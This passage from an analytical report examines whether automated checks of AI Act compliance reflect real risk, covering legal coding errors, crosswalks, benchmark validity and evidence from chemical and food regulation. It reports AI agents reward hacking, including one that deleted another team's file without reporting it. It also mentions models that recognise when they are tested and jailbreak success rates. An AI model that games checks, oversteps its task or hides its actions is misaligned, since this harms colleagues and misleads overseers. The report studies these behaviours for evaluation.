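None of the nine computer science teams recognised that "undue hardship" is legally ambiguous. Six copied the phrase into a question and left the user to interpret it, two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one dropped the exception. All six mixed teams saw the ambiguity. One told users to consult a lawyer, and the other five made the standard stricter so that a program could apply it. Many of the law students replaced "minimal standard of living", a phrase from the case law, with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people who live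 above it.

The strict readings harmed debtors, who had no part in writing the tools. Under the AI Act, the firm that has to pass the check often chooses the threshold or buys the tool that contains it, so the pressure is probably towards leniency. In both cases, the need for an exact cutoff changes the rule, and the people the rule protects have no say in the change.

Of the 19 computer scientists, 15 would have let court clerks record their tool's output as the official outcome of a case, but none of the six law students would. Escher and colleagues caution that their setup resembles a legal hackathon or a small nonprofit project more than a well-funded commercial product. The two teams that succeeded both kept discussing what the law meant. In the successful mixed team, the law student also learned enough about the code to write instructions that followed its structure.

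Witt and colleagues tested whether agreeing on terms in advance would increase the overlap between coders. Three legally trained research assistants independently coded four exceptions in Australia's Copyright Act, including those for research and for news reporting. A week later, after spending two hours together drafting a shared list of terms, they coded three other sections. The next table gives the average overlap between pairs of coders. The "cleaned" figures were calculated after the researchers had standardised names and tenses and repaired faulty rule structures.

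| Overlap between coders | First week | Second week, with shared terms |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as submitted | 4% | 58% |
| Terms, cleaned | 40% | 85% |
| Rules, as submitted | 0% | 1% |
| Rules, cleaned | 17% | 39% |

The first-week figures exaggerate the disagreement, because coders can express "if A or B, then C" as one rule or as two and mean the same thing. The improvement is also uncertain, because there were only three participants and they coded different sections each week. But some differences changed the meaning of the law. The Act lists matters to which "regard shall be had" in deciding whether a use is fair, and one coder treated them as plain facts instead of obligations. The same coder merged "research or study" into one term, although an Australian court had considered the two separately.

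Coders can also agree on a reading that is wrong, so Witt and colleagues add a separate legal review. In it, the coders read each section in the context of the whole Act, consider its purpose and test the code against decided cases. When a term is too vague to settle, the coder marks it for a person to interpret. AI compliance teams can copy most of this, but they have no court decisions on the high-risk duties to test their code against, because those duties do not apply yet.

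Coding a law wrongly can do great harm. Australia's "robodebt" system matched data automatically to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare. Witt and colleagues recount that legal errors in its code led the government to claim hundreds of thousands of debts that people did not owe, and that a class action ended in a settlement worth more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars.

### Why a match in a crosswalk is not a pass

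Once a tool maker has written checks for one legal text, it can reuse them for another with little extra work by using a crosswalk, a table that matches clauses between the texts. A row in the table shows only that two clauses address the same subject. The clauses may still differ in what they require, what they apply to or what level they set.

BSI's comparison of Article 17 of the AI Act with ISO/IEC 42001 contains several near matches of this kind.

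| Article 17 requires | ISO/IEC 42001 offers |
|---|---|
| Design, verification and validation for each AI system | Requirements for the company's processes, with a choice of controls |
| Monitoring of the product after sale | Evaluation of the organisation's performance |
| A compliance strategy, including conformity assessment | Nothing |

A crosswalk could easily pair the two entries on monitoring. But a company might review its AI management every year and find that all staff finished their training and all audits took place on time. It would have evaluated its performance, but it may have collected no data on how its CV-sorting tool treats applicants. BSI sells both standards, so it gains if companies think they need both, but the Commission reached a similar conclusion when it ordered a separate standard.

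The two standards also start from different interests. According to its published scope, ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation use AI responsibly "in pursuing its objectives" and meet its obligations (ISO/IEC, 2026). CEN-CENELEC's draft of EN 18286 defines quality as meeting the regulatory requirements, including the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, and notes that this differs from ISO 9001, where quality includes customer expectations.

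The result of a risk assessment can depend on whose losses the company counts. A company that sells a hiring tool may see a small rise in wrongful rejections as a minor business risk, since rejected applicants seldom find out and rarely complain. The same rise may be serious when measured against the applicants' fundamental rights. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires companies to assess impacts on people such as these applicants, but a check that confirms only that a risk assessment exists does not show whose losses the company counted.

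Neither EN 18286 nor ISO/IEC 42001 is meant to replace the other. The draft of EN 18286 has an informative annex that maps its clauses to ISO/IEC 42001, and a separate one, Annex ZA, that covers its relationship to the AI Act. BSI describes EN 18286 as "not a replacement for 42001", and its product page, *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), suggests that companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 system use the mapping to build on what they have. This is a sensible use of the mapping, because it shows a company where to look for gaps.

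ISO/IEC 42001 has had a European edition, EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, since March 2026. A buyer could mistake the letters "EN", which mark a European standard, for official approval under the AI Act. A standard gives a presumption of conformity only if the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal.

Errors can also accumulate when a tool maker chains crosswalks. If a NIST subcategory roughly matches an ISO clause, and that clause roughly matches an article of the Act, the subcategory and the article may have little in common. The tool would still mark all three as met if a single test report were filed under each.

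### Checks that go out of date

A check that matches the law when it is written can stop matching later. Paul and Nandy's paper, posted in September 2026, still has the old start date for the high-risk duties. It was for a conference workshop, so they probably wrote it before lawmakers postponed the duties. Tao and colleagues' study, from the same month, also gives 2 August 2026 for most remaining obligations, without noting the later dates for high-risk systems. If specialists in the Act publish old dates, small tool makers will probably do so too.

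A check with an outdated deadline does limited damage when the new deadline is later, because it makes companies prepare early. An outdated list of banned practices is more dangerous. A 2025 questionnaire that covers only the original eight bans would not stop a system that generates intimate images of people without their consent, and the system's maker would have a report listing no prohibited practices.

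Standards also change. A tool maker who wrote checks from the October 2025 draft of EN 18286 has to compare them with the final text. Court decisions may later change what "appropriate" means in the Act, even if the wording stays the same.

Tao and colleagues recommend that makers keep a versioned store of legal rules, each linked to its source, so that they can update a rule when the law changes. Under Paul and Nandy's design, a new threshold requires only a change of settings. Neither method works unless somebody watches for changes in the law. A company also needs to know which checks it passed under the earlier version, so every stored result should include the date of the legal text used.

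### Inconsistent people and declared numbers

Defenders of automated checks can reply that people apply the law inconsistently too. US courts disagree about how to test for "undue hardship". Most federal appeals courts require a debtor to prove three things, including that the hardship is likely to last and that the debtor has tried in good faith to repay. Courts in two regional circuits use a more lenient test that weighs all the circumstances. The outcome can therefore depend on where the debtor lives. Human auditors of AI systems probably differ as well, but Paul and Nandy compared their bundle with only one audit team, so their study could not measure how much.

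The defenders' stronger argument is that people can challenge a declared threshold but not an auditor's private sense of what is adequate. Paul and Nandy write that if the choices stay hidden in a script, the claim of compliance is "no more auditable than a PDF". In this respect, a declared threshold is better than much current practice.

But only someone who can see the number and has standing to object can challenge it. The provider holds the record. An assessor or a public authority may obtain it, while a job applicant whom the system rejected will normally not know the record exists. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* raises a related concern, that rules enforced through code can make it harder for individuals to use legal remedies.

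A misreading of the law also spreads further through software. If one auditor misreads Article 14, the error affects that auditor's clients, but a misreading in a popular checker affects every user whose system raises the same question. When two courts disagree, they publish their reasons and a higher court can settle the matter. The checker gives all its users the same answer, so nobody has an obvious reason to doubt it. An open library of rules reduces this danger, because outsiders can read the code and a single correction reaches everyone who updates.

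## Whether a passing score reflects real risk

A check can follow the law closely and still pass a dangerous system, because what it examines may have little to do with harm. Its validity, meaning how well a pass reflects real risk, depends largely on whether it confirms that a document exists, that a process ran, or that the system behaved in a certain way.

### Documents, processes and behaviour

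The table applies each kind of check to one duty, robustness testing, for a chatbot like the one Paul and Nandy examined.

| What the check observes | Example | What a pass shows | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A document | The file holds a robustness report signed this year | Somebody wrote a report | Whether the tests took place, and what they found |
| A process | The release log shows 200 attacks on the current version | The company tests what it releases | Whether the system withstood the attacks |
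| Behaviour | The system withstood at least 90% of the 200 attacks | This version coped with most of these attacks | How it copes with other attacks, and what happens to customers |

In Paul and Nandy's test, attacks extracted the chatbot's hidden instructions in 23% of attempts. A check that a test report existed would have passed once someone filed that result, and a check of the release log would also have passed. Only a check that set a threshold for the chatbot's behaviour could have failed.

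Document and process checks are cheap and hard to dispute. A company with no robustness report probably didn't test, so failing a document check is informative even though passing one is not. But most of the verification activities that Buscemi and colleagues drew from the high-risk duties are checks of this kind, which do not test how the system behaves.

A system that withstands all 200 attacks in a behaviour check could still have a long-run failure rate as high as about 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence. Real attackers also use methods that the testers didn't think of. The harm to customers depends on how often they run into an attack and how much damage a successful one does, and the score measures neither.

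### How COMPL-AI builds a score

COMPL-AI is the best-known attempt to check behaviour against the AI Act. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) translates six ethical principles from the Act's preamble into technical requirements for large language models. It then matches the requirements with public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. The principle of human oversight has no benchmark because it concerns how people use a system and not the model alone.

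Each benchmark produces a score between 0 and 1. The software averages these scores into a score for each requirement, then for each principle, and then overall. Guldimann and colleagues chose simple averages because the Act does not rank its requirements.

None of the 12 models scored at the launch in October 2024 achieved full marks. These are the results for the model with the highest overall score and one of the two with the lowest.

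| Principle | GPT-4 Turbo | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Technical robustness and safety | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Privacy and data governance | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Transparency | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Overall | 0.84 | 0.72 |

Mistral-7B's main weakness doesn't show in its overall score. The model scored only 0.27 on resistance to cyberattacks, one of the two requirements behind its 0.40. All 12 models scored at least 0.96 on both privacy and well-being, so these two principles added about 0.39 points to every model's overall score. With a pass mark of 0.70, all 12 would have passed.

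The privacy result means less than it seems to. One test gives the model a person's name and looks for a private detail, such as an email address, that it may have memorised in training. Guldimann and colleagues had to guess which people to ask about because they had no access to most models' training data. Every model scored a perfect 1, which they attributed to the test's inability to detect memorisation.

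Other tests measure only part of what their names suggest. COMPL-AI tests "interpretability" by measuring calibration, which is how well a model's confidence in its answers matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model would help a recruiter, but calibration does not explain why the model ranked one applicant below another. Guldimann and colleagues found no adequate tool for explainability, so they gave it no score.

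They were open about these limits. They concluded that no popular model complied with the Act, but mainly because companies disclosed too little about their training, so the finding is about documentation. They also wrote that the scores could not be used to judge compliance until official standards existed. The danger is that others will use such scores as a pass mark without these warnings.

ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI say they are renewing the benchmarks in *COMPL-AI*, partly because strong models come close to full marks on some tests and some test questions have leaked into training data. They also plan to support the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Old and new scores are not comparable, even for the same benchmark, so a company cannot show progress by comparing them.

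The published task list now has 27 entries. Nine test general ability in areas such as mathematics, coding and science, and none tests privacy, copyright or watermarking.

### Which risks the questions cover

A score can also mislead when the test leaves out the most serious risks. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani et al., 2025) examined this problem for the most capable general-purpose models. The Code of Practice lists 13 capabilities, such as the ability to evade human oversight, and 9 tendencies, such as discriminatory bias, that providers of these models should assess.

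Prandi and colleagues had a language model label what each of the 194,955 questions in six public benchmarks tested. They compared its labels with human experts' labels on 597 questions and found substantial agreement. They then linked what the questions tested to the four systemic risks named in the Code.

| Systemic risk | Linked questions | Share of all questions | Largest group among them |
|---|---|---|---|
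| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88% | 104,640 on made-up answers |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 3,396 | 1.7% | 1,857 on harmful use of abilities |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 1,353 on lawlessness |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 813 on misalignment |

The totals make coverage look better than it is. Most of the 813 misalignment questions come from philosophy exams and test whether a model knows ethical theories, not whether it acts on them. Without these questions, only 31 questions cover loss of control. No question tests whether a model can evade oversight, copy or improve itself, or do AI research.

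Even the 88% for manipulation is mostly a result of how the questions were labelled. Any wrong answer to a factual question could count as a made-up answer, so most of the category is ordinary exam questions. Only 642 questions test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive people.

Question counts are a rough measure, since one realistic test of whether an agent escapes its environment could be more informative than 100,000 exam questions. Prandi and colleagues mostly chose benchmarks that large developers commonly report, but they left out SecureBio, a biological-risk test that their own survey found in use at OpenAI and Anthropic. They also excluded confidential evaluations by outside specialists. The study therefore shows that widely used public benchmarks are insufficient for the Code, but not that developers never test for the missing risks. Newer public tests now cover some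 of those risks.

A provider could truthfully report testing its model on nearly 200,000 benchmark questions and still have learned almost nothing about loss of control. A compliance check that verifies only whether the provider ran recognised benchmarks would miss this.

### Safety scores that track general ability

Some safety benchmarks mostly reflect how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks with measures of general ability across dozens of models. Many safety scores rose closely in line with general ability and with the computing power used in training. The paper warns that developers could present ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety, which it calls safetywashing.

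COMPL-AI's published results show a similar pattern. Across its 12 models, capability scores have a correlation of about 0.78 with robustness scores (1 would be a perfect correlation), about 0.81 with scores for resistance to cyberattacks, and about −0.3 with fairness scores. Guldimann and colleagues did not calculate these correlations, and 12 models are too few for precise figures. Still, a developer that trained a larger model would probably have raised its robustness score without any work on safety, though its fairness score might not have changed.

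A test can be useful even if its scores correlate with a model's general ability. A more capable model may cope better with misspelled or reworded questions, which benefits customers whatever the cause. Article 15 also requires accuracy, which is largely a matter of ability. The correlation matters most when a company offers the score as evidence that its safety measures work, or when greater ability creates new dangers. For example, a model that writes better code may score higher on robustness and also be better at breaking into computer systems.

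### Correct once and correct every time

Most benchmarks give credit for a single correct answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models also get the same easy question right repeatedly. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam, and grouped them into families of four close variants.

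The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently, across repeated tries and across the variants in a family, the same five averaged 86%, with scores from about 81% to 92%. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

A check with a 95% threshold would pass all five models if it counted single tries and fail all five if it required consistency across repeated tries. Both results would be accurate. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to "perform consistently", which favours the stricter check, but it does not say how many tries a provider should count.

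If errors are independent, a system that gets each step right 97% of the time completes a 20-step task without an error only 54% of the time. A customer who asks one question would rarely notice a problem, but a company that uses the system to process whole insurance claims would notice one every day.

Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one model on a panel of five had failed it, so the exam concentrates on known weak spots, and the 86% doesn't estimate how often models fail at everyday tasks. Most of the wrong answers (73%) involved understanding images, so a company that uses a model only for text should expect a different result. The exam covers only single questions and answers, not longer tasks with tools.

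Attackers are also more likely to succeed if they can keep trying. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions on chemical weapons succeed. A single attempt succeeds 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 95% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn and some requests may never work. Even so, a check that accepts a model for withstanding 94% of attacks leaves a large risk if nothing stops a user from trying again.

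### Passing by cheating

Another test in the tracker, which Gray Swan launched in December 2026, examines how an agent reaches its result. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with software tools. An agent cheats, or "reward hacks", when it takes a shortcut that meets the scoring criteria but defeats the purpose of the task.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

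GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the worst, in 62.8%. If one company built an agent on GPT-6.2 Astra and another built one on Gemini 3.8 Flash, and both ran the same test and filed the report, a check that confirms testing took place would pass both. A company that wants to know which agent might delete a colleague's file needs the test result.

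These rates come from scenarios that Gray Swan wrote, and an agent in ordinary work may have fewer opportunities to cheat. The ranking is more informative than the exact percentages, though it could also change with different scenarios. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data, which means outsiders cannot judge whether the scenarios resemble their own use. The tracker reports results for models, but a company's finished product may add restrictions that prevent some of the cheating, or tools that create new opportunities for it.

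Cheating also undermines other scores. NIST reviewed records of earlier agent tests and found agents that had solved tasks with information they weren't supposed to have. One example came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks that COMPL-AI now includes. If an agent finds the solution instead of working it out, the test records a success that the agent would not repeat on a new problem.

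Cheating on tests is difficult to detect. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute used a language model to read the full record of each test run and flag actions that broke the rules. The institute treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases, and NIST gives a similar caveat. A company could therefore meet its own 5% limit on cheating by using a weak monitor. Some models also recognise when they are being tested, so their behaviour in tests can be a poor guide to their behaviour in use.

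### Looking at systems after release

One way to repair a weak test is to compare its results with what happens to real users. Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to do this through post-market monitoring, in which they follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. If the advice chatbot invents 3% of its answers in the release test but 7% in real conversations, monitoring should reveal that the test questions are too easy or out of date.

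Monitoring works only where the provider can see the outcome. An employer that uses a CV-sorting tool learns how well the people it hired perform, but not how the rejected applicants would have done, so the data omit wrongful rejections, the harm that matters most here. To help find them, recruiters could review a random sample of rejected CVs without knowing the tool's result. This takes staff time, and it still replaces the true outcome with a recruiter's opinion. The provider also depends on the employer to share the results.

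Article 73 also requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The deadline is generally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but 10 days for a death and two days for widespread breaches or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

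Incident reports are based on harm, which none of the benchmarks above measures directly, but the provider must establish a link between its system and the harm, or at least a reasonable likelihood of one. That is easier for a medical device that gives a wrong dose than for a hiring tool that rejects slightly too many older applicants. A careful provider that looks for incidents will also report more of them than a careless one. Authorities would need to know how often people use each system, and how hard its provider looks for incidents, before they could treat a low count as a sign of safety.

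An automated check can reduce monitoring and incident reporting to paperwork if it confirms only that a monitoring plan exists and that somebody has filled in the incident form. A stronger check would compare the error rate in use with the error rate at release and raise an alarm when the gap between them grows. Both duties will matter in practice only once the high-risk rules apply.

### Arguing from evidence to safety

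A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Companies in aviation, rail and nuclear power have long written them. For the advice chatbot, the main claim might be that it is unlikely to cause customers serious financial loss. The company would break this down into smaller claims and give evidence for each.

| Claim | Evidence the company could offer |
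|---|---|
| The test questions resemble what customers ask | A comparison with a random sample of real conversations |
| Answers stay correct when customers rephrase a question | Repeated tests with close variants |
| Staff catch dangerous advice in time | Trials in which staff review answers with known errors |
| The evidence still applies after a change | New tests whenever the search index changes |

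A safety case requires the company to explain why a test score is evidence about harm. A bundle may record only that the chatbot scored 0.92, but in a safety case the company must also justify concluding from that score that "customers are unlikely to lose money". An assessor can then challenge that reasoning. For example, if staff read the answers only after customers have acted on them, the third claim fails whatever the score.

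A well-organised argument can still be wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared it had missed the serious hazard. Many of them assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork.

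The same could happen with AI, since the company that writes the argument also wants to sell the product. Software can check that every claim has evidence attached, but it cannot reliably judge whether the evidence supports the claim or whether the company forgot a hazard. A safety case therefore needs a critical reader with enough time and expertise, which makes it far more expensive than a bundle that runs in 45 minutes.

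### What a direct test would require

The studies above compare tests with the law, with general ability or with stricter tests. None was designed to compare a system's check results with the harm it later caused. Such a study would record the scores of many systems at release, then count incidents per thousand or million uses. If systems with higher scores caused fewer incidents in similar uses, the checks would have some validity. The study would also need to include systems that failed, because otherwise there would be nothing to compare the passing systems with.

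The comparison would be difficult even with good data. Companies tend to give their best-tested systems the most demanding work, so a hospital system with excellent scores may cause more harm than an untested tool that suggests films. Serious incidents may also be so rare that researchers would need data from many systems or many years to see a difference.

Companies can test whether their own checks are valid on a smaller scale. For example, the advice chatbot's owner could have experts mark a random sample of real responses each month and record whether the error rate falls when the score on its fixed set of test questions rises. If it doesn't, the company should replace the questions.

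## When requiring firms to manage their own risks has reduced harm

An automated check does little for safety if the duty it checks does not reduce harm, even when the check is valid and the rule is coded accurately. Most duties in the AI Act's high-risk rules, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 concern how firms manage their own risks. Since the Act's high-risk rules don't apply yet, the best evidence on this type of rule comes from other fields, mainly toxic chemicals and food.

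### Three ways to regulate a risk

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies rules by the stage of a firm's work they target. A technology-based rule targets the firm's actions by naming the equipment or method it must use. A performance-based rule targets the result and lets the firm decide how to reach it. A management-based rule targets the firm's planning and usually also requires it to follow its plan.

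A regulator could use any of these for a tool that ranks job applicants:

| Type of rule | What it might require of the provider |
|---|---|
| Technology-based | Remove names and photographs from CVs before ranking them |
| Performance-based | Keep the gap in wrongful rejections between men and women below a fixed limit |
| Management-based | Investigate how the tool could treat applicants unfairly, decide what to do about it and keep records |

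Technology-based rules suit industries in which firms are alike and their methods change slowly. Performance-based rules suit risks that a regulator can measure cheaply. Coglianese and Lazer see the strongest case for management-based rules where firms vary and results are hard to measure. Food processing is an example. The US Food and Drug Administration found that no two juice makers worked the same way, even when their products were comparable. Laboratory tests of fresh meat can take so long that producers have to ship the meat before the results arrive.

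Requiring firms to manage their own risks suits cases where the regulator cannot measure the result or prescribe a method. The requirement is also hard to enforce in these cases, because the regulator may be unable to tell a good plan from a bad one.

### Why a firm might avoid looking for risks

Coglianese and Lazer model a firm as making two decisions. It first decides whether to pay for planning. Planning reveals what the firm would gain or lose by carrying out the plan, and the firm then decides whether to do so. The regulator can penalise a firm for failing to plan, for failing to act on its plan, or for both. What the regulator needs to enforce depends on which steps the firm would take anyway.

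| Does planning pay for the firm? | Does carrying out the plan pay? | What the regulator must enforce | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing | Voluntary schemes for reducing waste |
| No | Yes | Planning | A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals |
| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan | A firm that finds a cleaner process but would lose money by using it |
| No | No | Both | Food safety |

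Coglianese and Lazer think the last case is probably the most common. It seems to fit the hiring tool, because rejected applicants suffer most of the harm from its errors. A voluntary text such as the NIST framework fits the first case, so it should change firms' behavior little unless they benefit from both planning and acting. Customers who insist on a certificate can create that benefit.

Requiring firms to act on what their planning reveals, without requiring them to plan, can backfire. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so the firm plans if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a public benefit that the regulator would force the firm to provide at a cost of $2 million, the firm expects to lose $100,000 on top of the cost of planning, so it is better off not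 planning.

An AI provider that suspects its hiring tool is biased is in a similar position, because a thorough investigation could require it to rebuild the tool. Article 9 suits this case because it requires providers both to identify risks and to adopt measures against them. But a check that only confirms that a risk assessment exists enforces planning at most, and gives the provider no reason to investigate thoroughly or act on what it finds.

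### Planning laws for toxic chemicals

The largest study of such rules covers factories. In the 1990s, 14 US states began requiring plants to plan how they would reduce their use or release of toxic chemicals. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared plants under these laws with plants elsewhere, using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing sites. Plants under the laws had larger decreases in the total weight of toxic chemicals they released. They were also more likely to practise source reduction, which means creating less pollution instead of treating it afterwards.

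*Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, Stavins and Miller's final report on the grant behind this research, says that plants under planning laws reduced their releases "by 30% more" than other plants. Read literally, this means that if other plants cut their releases by 10%, the plants with planning duties cut theirs by 13%. It could also mean that releases fell by a further 30%, which would be a much larger gap.

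The comparison controlled for other regulations, characteristics of the plants and the environmental preferences of each state's residents, so it is much stronger evidence than a before-and-after count. But the states that chose to pass these laws may have differed from the others in ways the controls missed. The laws also required plants to file public progress reports. Plants may have cut pollution because neighbours and competitors could see their figures, in which case a planning duty without publication would achieve less.

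Plants also report their own releases, and many of the figures are estimates. A plant must report a chemical only if it uses more than a threshold amount. Stavins and Miller describe a hypothetical plant that releases 500 pounds each of two chemicals in one year. The next year it releases 495 pounds of the first and stops reporting the second because its use has fallen just below the threshold. Its reported releases drop from 1,000 pounds to 495, but its true releases may be as high as 995.

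This problem could explain up to 40% of the reported decline in releases in Massachusetts. It would distort Bennear's comparison only if plants under planning laws dropped below the threshold more often than other plants, which is plausible where falling below the threshold also exempts a plant from planning.

Massachusetts requires plants that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to write a plan and have a state-authorised planner certify it, but they don't have to carry it out. In one survey, about 80% of plants had still carried out at least some of the projects they identified. The state reported that toxic emissions fell by 87% between 1990 and 1999. If the threshold problem accounts for 40% of that fall, the true decline would be about 52%. Coglianese and Lazer point out that many other New England states also had better-than-average declines without a comparable law.

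### Smaller and conflicting results

Other studies of pollution prevention found smaller effects. Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, followed nearly 6,500 plants from 1988 to 2003 and found that state programmes reduced a plant's annual releases by 11% to 15% on average. Unlike the planning laws that Bennear studied, these programmes mostly offered advice, training, grants or awards, and some charged filing fees or fined plants that didn't report.

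Advice reduced releases only for chemicals that conventional rules did not cover. Fees and fines changed releases only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. According to *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, an earlier version of the study, programmes that improved monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators could verify the figures. A rise could simply mean that plants had begun to report more honestly.

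Bui and Kapon also reviewed earlier research on voluntary environmental programmes and found no consensus. In one federal programme, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited more than 5,000 companies to halve their releases of 17 priority chemicals. Participants met the targets early. Two studies credited the programme, and two found that it had no significant effect. Its effect is hard to isolate because all 17 chemicals also fell under the Clean Air Act, which could have caused the reductions, and because companies already cutting pollution may be more willing to join.

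*The Impact of Pollution Prevention on Toxic Environmental Releases* (Ranson, Cox and colleagues, 2015) studied 334,000 source-reduction projects at 21,550 plants. It compared releases of each targeted chemical with releases of other chemicals at the same plant, and of the same chemical at other plants in the industry. The average project cut releases of the targeted chemical by 9% to 16% in its first year.

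Changing raw materials, for example by substituting a different chemical, caused a large decrease. Inventory control, such as better labelling and using materials before they expire, had no detectable effect. Two plants could therefore both complete their plans and score the same on a check that counted completed projects, with very different results for the people living nearby.

### How hazard analysis works in food

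In food safety, the main management-based system is Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). It has become standard around the world, and the US government requires it for meat, poultry, seafood and juice. A juice maker would follow these steps:

1. Draw a flow chart of production and identify what could go wrong at each stage. Fruit may arrive carrying dangerous bacteria, for example.
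2. Find the critical control points, the stages at which the maker can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. Heating the juice is one.
3. Set a limit for each point, such as a minimum temperature and heating time.
4. Decide how to measure whether the process stays within the limit, and how often.
5. Plan what to do when it doesn't. The maker must find and remove the cause, prevent a recurrence and keep affected juice off the market.
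6. Check that the whole plan works.
7. Keep records that an inspector can examine.

Much of this resembles an automated check of an AI system, which also has a threshold, a schedule and a stored result. The important difference is in the third step. Food scientists can measure how many bacteria survive at a given temperature, so the limit has a known relationship to the hazard. The 0.5% limit on personal data in ETSI's example is the amount of leakage an engineering team was willing to accept.

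In *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule*, Minor and Parrett (2017) estimated that the rule, issued in 2001, prevented between 462 and 508 juice-related illnesses a year and that its benefits compared favourably with its cost. They used national records of foodborne illness from 1998 to 2008, which cover years before and after the rule was issued. Their difference-in-differences method compares the change in a group affected by a rule with the change in an unaffected group, which removes trends common to both.

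This study measures illnesses, so it is more relevant to safety than a study of paperwork or even of pollution. The effect is small compared with the 76 million foodborne illnesses that US health officials estimated for a year in the late 1990s, but juice is a narrow sector and many illnesses are never officially recorded. Outbreaks are also irregular, so a few large ones before the rule could strongly influence the estimate.

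The juice rule is not purely management-based, because it also requires processors to reduce the most resistant dangerous microbe likely to occur in the juice by a factor of 100,000, usually by heating. If a glass of untreated juice contained 10,000 of these microbes, treatment would leave an average of one microbe per ten glasses. Minor and Parrett's result covers the whole rule, so it does not show how much of the effect came from the hazard analysis and how much from the required treatment.

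### Meat and seafood

The US Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to write and follow their own plans for controlling food safety hazards, known as HACCP plans, and also set limits on bacteria. After the rules took effect in the late 1990s, the share of samples containing Salmonella fell by about 10% to 60%, depending on the product. Illnesses from seven major foodborne bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer caution that these figures do not control for other causes.

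In 2000 and 2001 the USDA reviewed 47 plants in depth and found significant violations at 44 and incomplete hazard analyses at 42. The 47 plants were fewer than 1% of the total and may not have been typical. If most plants did have poor analyses, though, the drop in Salmonella must have come from partial compliance, from the limits on bacteria or from something unrelated to the rules.

USDA inspectors were present at every meat plant, but they lacked the expertise to judge whether a plant's hazard control plan was well designed. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said it could take up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. A plant could therefore be inspected often without anyone having examined its hazard analysis.

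For seafood, the FDA inspected each processor only about once a year and looked at a single product line. During about half of these visits the line was not running, so inspectors could examine only the paperwork. Three years after the rule took effect, most processors' plans still did not comply with it. The FDA did find better sanitary practices, but unlike the USDA it did not track bacteria in the products. It is unknown whether the rule reduced illness.

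The results for chemical accidents are also uncertain. Damage claims in the industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, and both companies and unions supported the new management rules. But the two rules date from 1992 and 1996, so they cannot explain the whole decline.

### What separated success from failure

No study varied all the relevant conditions at once, so an explanation has to combine results from different programmes. Measurement mattered in several of them. Fees and fines affected releases only when regulators could easily monitor the chemicals. Measurement also lets a firm notice that its own plan isn't working.

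Researchers can evaluate a rule only if somebody counts the outcome, which creates a selection problem. Theorists recommend management-based rules for risks that are hard to measure, but the best evidence that these rules work concerns pounds of chemicals and cases of illness, which can be counted. Success in these fields is weaker evidence that the rules reduce risks nobody can count.

A firm also needs an effective way to reduce the risk. Juice makers could use heat, and some plants could replace a toxic raw material. Stavins and Miller conclude that management-based rules are most useful where effort to manage a risk is strongly linked to reducing it. Where nobody knows how to reduce the risk, better planning may do little more than help a firm describe it.

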